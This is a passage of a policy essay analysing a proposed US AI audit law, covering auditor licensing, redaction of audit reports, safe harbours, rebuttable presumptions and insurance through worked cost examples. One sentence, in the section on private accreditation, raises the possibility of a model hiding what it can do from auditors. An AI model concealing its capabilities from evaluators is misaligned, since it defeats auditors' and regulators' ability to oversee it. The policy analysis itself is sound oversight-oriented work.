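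A developer could still release a model before any outsider had assessed it. The bill requires the developer to publish a safety report by the day of release, but outside assessments are scheduled separately. If one assessment report came out in January and the next in July, the company could train a new model and release it in April. The assessor would have continuing access and might notice a danger before July, but it would have no power to delay the release.

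The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports for the most capable models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this provision targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first federal audits would be due in January 2028, just as the Illinois requirement starts. If it passed later, there would be a gap, because the states would lose their powers before the federal audits began.

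### Licensing the auditors

To get a licence under the bill, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Commerce Department would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

That second condition could be hard to apply. A strict reading might exclude METR, whose donors include investors in Anthropic, and Accenture, which is building an evaluation business with Anthropic, but a loose reading might let in almost anyone. The bill leaves the details to regulations and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how independent the licensed organisations are.

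An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer then ignored. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems. It also encourages them to list every weakness they can think of, in case one later causes a disaster, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

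A careless assessor would risk little beyond losing its licence. The bill protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by "willful misconduct", which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

One practical argument for this protection is that few firms would accept the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them, and a non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay for even one billion-dollar disaster. But supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits, where the threat of ruin helps keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition itself points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. A law could cap an assessor's liability for carelessness instead of removing it.

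Private accreditation is developing alongside these laws. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects data, with technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. Frequent testing suits products that change every few weeks. But a firm experienced in checking access controls may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and Desai accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess everything.

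### What auditors may publish

So far, developers and auditors have settled by contract what becomes public. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews but not its later risk analysis.

The FRONTIER Act would replace these private deals with a general rule. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would have to publish a summary and the full text. It could black out trade secrets, personal information and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction. The Illinois law has its own rules on publishing audit results and keeping the records (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

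The bill also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover far too much. A bioweapon filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a developer might remove the finding that its filter had been switched off for a year. Keeping that secret is sensible while the gap is open, but not after the company has closed it. Security researchers customarily report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. The bill sets no date on which a redaction expires.

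The developer would publish the report, and the bill gives auditors no separate right to do so. The Commerce Department would review redactions that the federal government or a participating state attorney general thought went too far, but only in the licensed assessments of the largest companies. Journalists and researchers couldn't start a review, and they couldn't get the assessment through freedom-of-information law because the bill exempts it.

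The bill is unclear about whether the government would receive unredacted reports of the yearly compliance audits. One clause has the developer send the Commerce Department a redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. If the department received only the redacted report, officials could not check whether the redactions were justified.

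Desai wants audit reports to make their scope, limits and main findings clear to customers as well as regulators. The case for keeping these parts secret is also the weakest, because a developer rarely needs to hide how long the auditors spent, which version they tested or what they asked for and didn't get.

### What immunity does to a precaution

Lawmakers also have to decide how liable a company should be if it passes an audit and its model then harms someone. A *safe harbour* is a rule that reduces or removes a company's liability if it meets a condition, such as passing an audit.

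Suppose a developer passes an audit that covers catastrophic risks, which the FRONTIER Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Criminals could also use the model to run thousands of separate scams, which the audit doesn't cover. The developer estimates a 2% chance that these scams will cost their victims $1 billion in total. Better fraud detection would cost $5 million and reduce the chance to 1%.

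| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to victims | $20 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost to a developer that is liable | $20 million | $15 million |
| Expected cost to a developer that is immune | $0 | $5 million |

A liable developer that spends $5 million on the precaution reduces its expected payments by $10 million, so the precaution is worth buying. An immune developer has no such payments to reduce, so the law gives it no financial reason to spend the $5 million, though it might do so out of conscience or to protect its reputation.

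The table assumes that a liable developer pays whenever the harm happens, but victims often have to prove negligence. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that test, skipping the fraud detection would be negligent, because it would cost $5 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm. Full immunity would keep courts from applying the test at all.

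A narrower safe harbour could protect the developer only against harms that the audit covered. The developer would still be liable for the scams, so it would still pay for the precaution. But the same problem can arise within the audit's scope. If an engineer discovers a week after the audit that the bioweapon filter fails in Welsh, a developer with immunity has no financial reason to fix it.

Immunity is especially hard to defend if the audit uses a lenient standard. A model with $20 billion in benefits would pass the FRONTIER Act's test with or without the fraud detection, so passing wouldn't show that the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill sensibly gives developers no immunity, and its limits on state law don't affect generally applicable laws, presumably including ordinary negligence law.

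### The case for a safe harbour

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Transparency Coalition's account of the enacted version mentions working groups and standards but no such protection.

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits. An audit can produce evidence that the company knew about a danger, which a victim's lawyer can later use in court. Employers in New York had the same reason to keep unfavourable bias audits to themselves. Protection from lawsuits would offset that risk.

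In some circumstances the trade could leave the public safer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer will accept an audit only in exchange for immunity. The audit would lead it to fix flaws, reducing the chance of a separate $1 billion disaster from 5% to 2% and preventing $30 million in expected harm. Once immune, the developer drops the fraud detection, which adds $10 million in expected harm. The public is $20 million better off than with no audit. If the audit only reduced the chance of disaster from 5% to 4.5%, it would prevent $5 million, and the public would be $5 million worse off.

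The argument therefore depends on how much the audit improves safety and whether the developer would have refused it otherwise. Both are doubtful for the leading companies. Six of them have promised to hire auditors without immunity in return, and Illinois will soon make audits compulsory for large developers. A safe harbour might do more to persuade smaller developers that no law covers to accept audits, or to persuade large ones to give auditors much deeper access than they have to.

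The other main benefit is certainty. Nobody yet knows what precautions a court will expect from the developer of a very capable model. A company might hold back a useful medical model because it can't tell whether a jury would think 500 tests were enough. With a clear standard, the company would know in advance what it had to do.

But certainty about a poor standard mainly benefits the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If lawmakers fixed a standard now, developers would have a financial reason to meet it exactly and little reason to adopt better tests later. Some of the uncertainty would also shift to victims, who could no longer recover their losses if the standard turned out to be wrong.

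A safe harbour would also give developers a reason to prefer lenient auditors, and under most of these rules the developer chooses its auditor. If a pass protects a company from $20 million in expected claims, a lenient auditor could be worth up to $20 million more to it than a strict one that might fail it. A developer that stays liable after a pass has at least some reason to prefer a thorough auditor, because it will have to pay for any harm from problems the auditor misses. This is a strong argument against full immunity, independent of the moral case for keeping developers answerable.

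### Presumptions and insurance

Lawmakers could give a passed audit some legal weight without making it a complete defence. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court would assume that an audited developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, for example with evidence that the company knew its filter was failing.

How well this works depends on how hard the presumption is to overturn. In the fraud example, suppose victims would win 80% of the time without a presumption, whether or not the developer had taken the precaution. The precaution would then save the developer $8 million in expected payments, more than its $5 million cost. If the presumption reduces the victims' chance of winning to 60%, the precaution saves $6 million and is still worth taking. If it reduces their chance to 40%, the precaution saves only $4 million, so the developer comes out $1 million ahead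 by skipping it. An immune developer would come out $5 million ahead by skipping it.

Victims also need evidence, and the company holds most of it. A presumption would be fairer if victims had a right to see the full audit file in court. The FRONTIER Act would at least require developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as they offer a model and for five years afterwards. A law could also cancel the presumption if the developer hid information from the auditor, ignored a recommendation or significantly changed the model after the audit. Even OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan describes it, does not propose a blanket safe harbour.

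Compulsory insurance deals with a different weakness in liability, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer in the example is a start-up worth $100 million, a $1 billion claim would cost it only $100 million. The precaution would reduce its expected payments from $2 million to $1 million, so the developer wouldn't spend $5 million on the precaution, even though it is fully liable.

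If the start-up had to buy insurance for the whole $1 billion, the premium would have to cover an expected loss of $20 million without fraud detection and $10 million with it. Spending $5 million on fraud detection could therefore save the start-up about $10 million a year on its premium, provided the insurer could verify that the detection worked. The insurer would want an audit for this reason. It would also be better placed than the developer to choose and pay the auditor because it, unlike the developer, would lose money if the auditor were too lenient.

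Insurance against AI disasters is hard to price because nobody has records of them comparable to the millions of accidents on file with car insurers. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, the kind of loss insurers try hardest to avoid. They might charge more than most start-ups could pay, or refuse to cover the largest disasters. A government could cover losses above some limit, as several do for nuclear accidents, but developers would then have less reason to prevent the worst outcomes.
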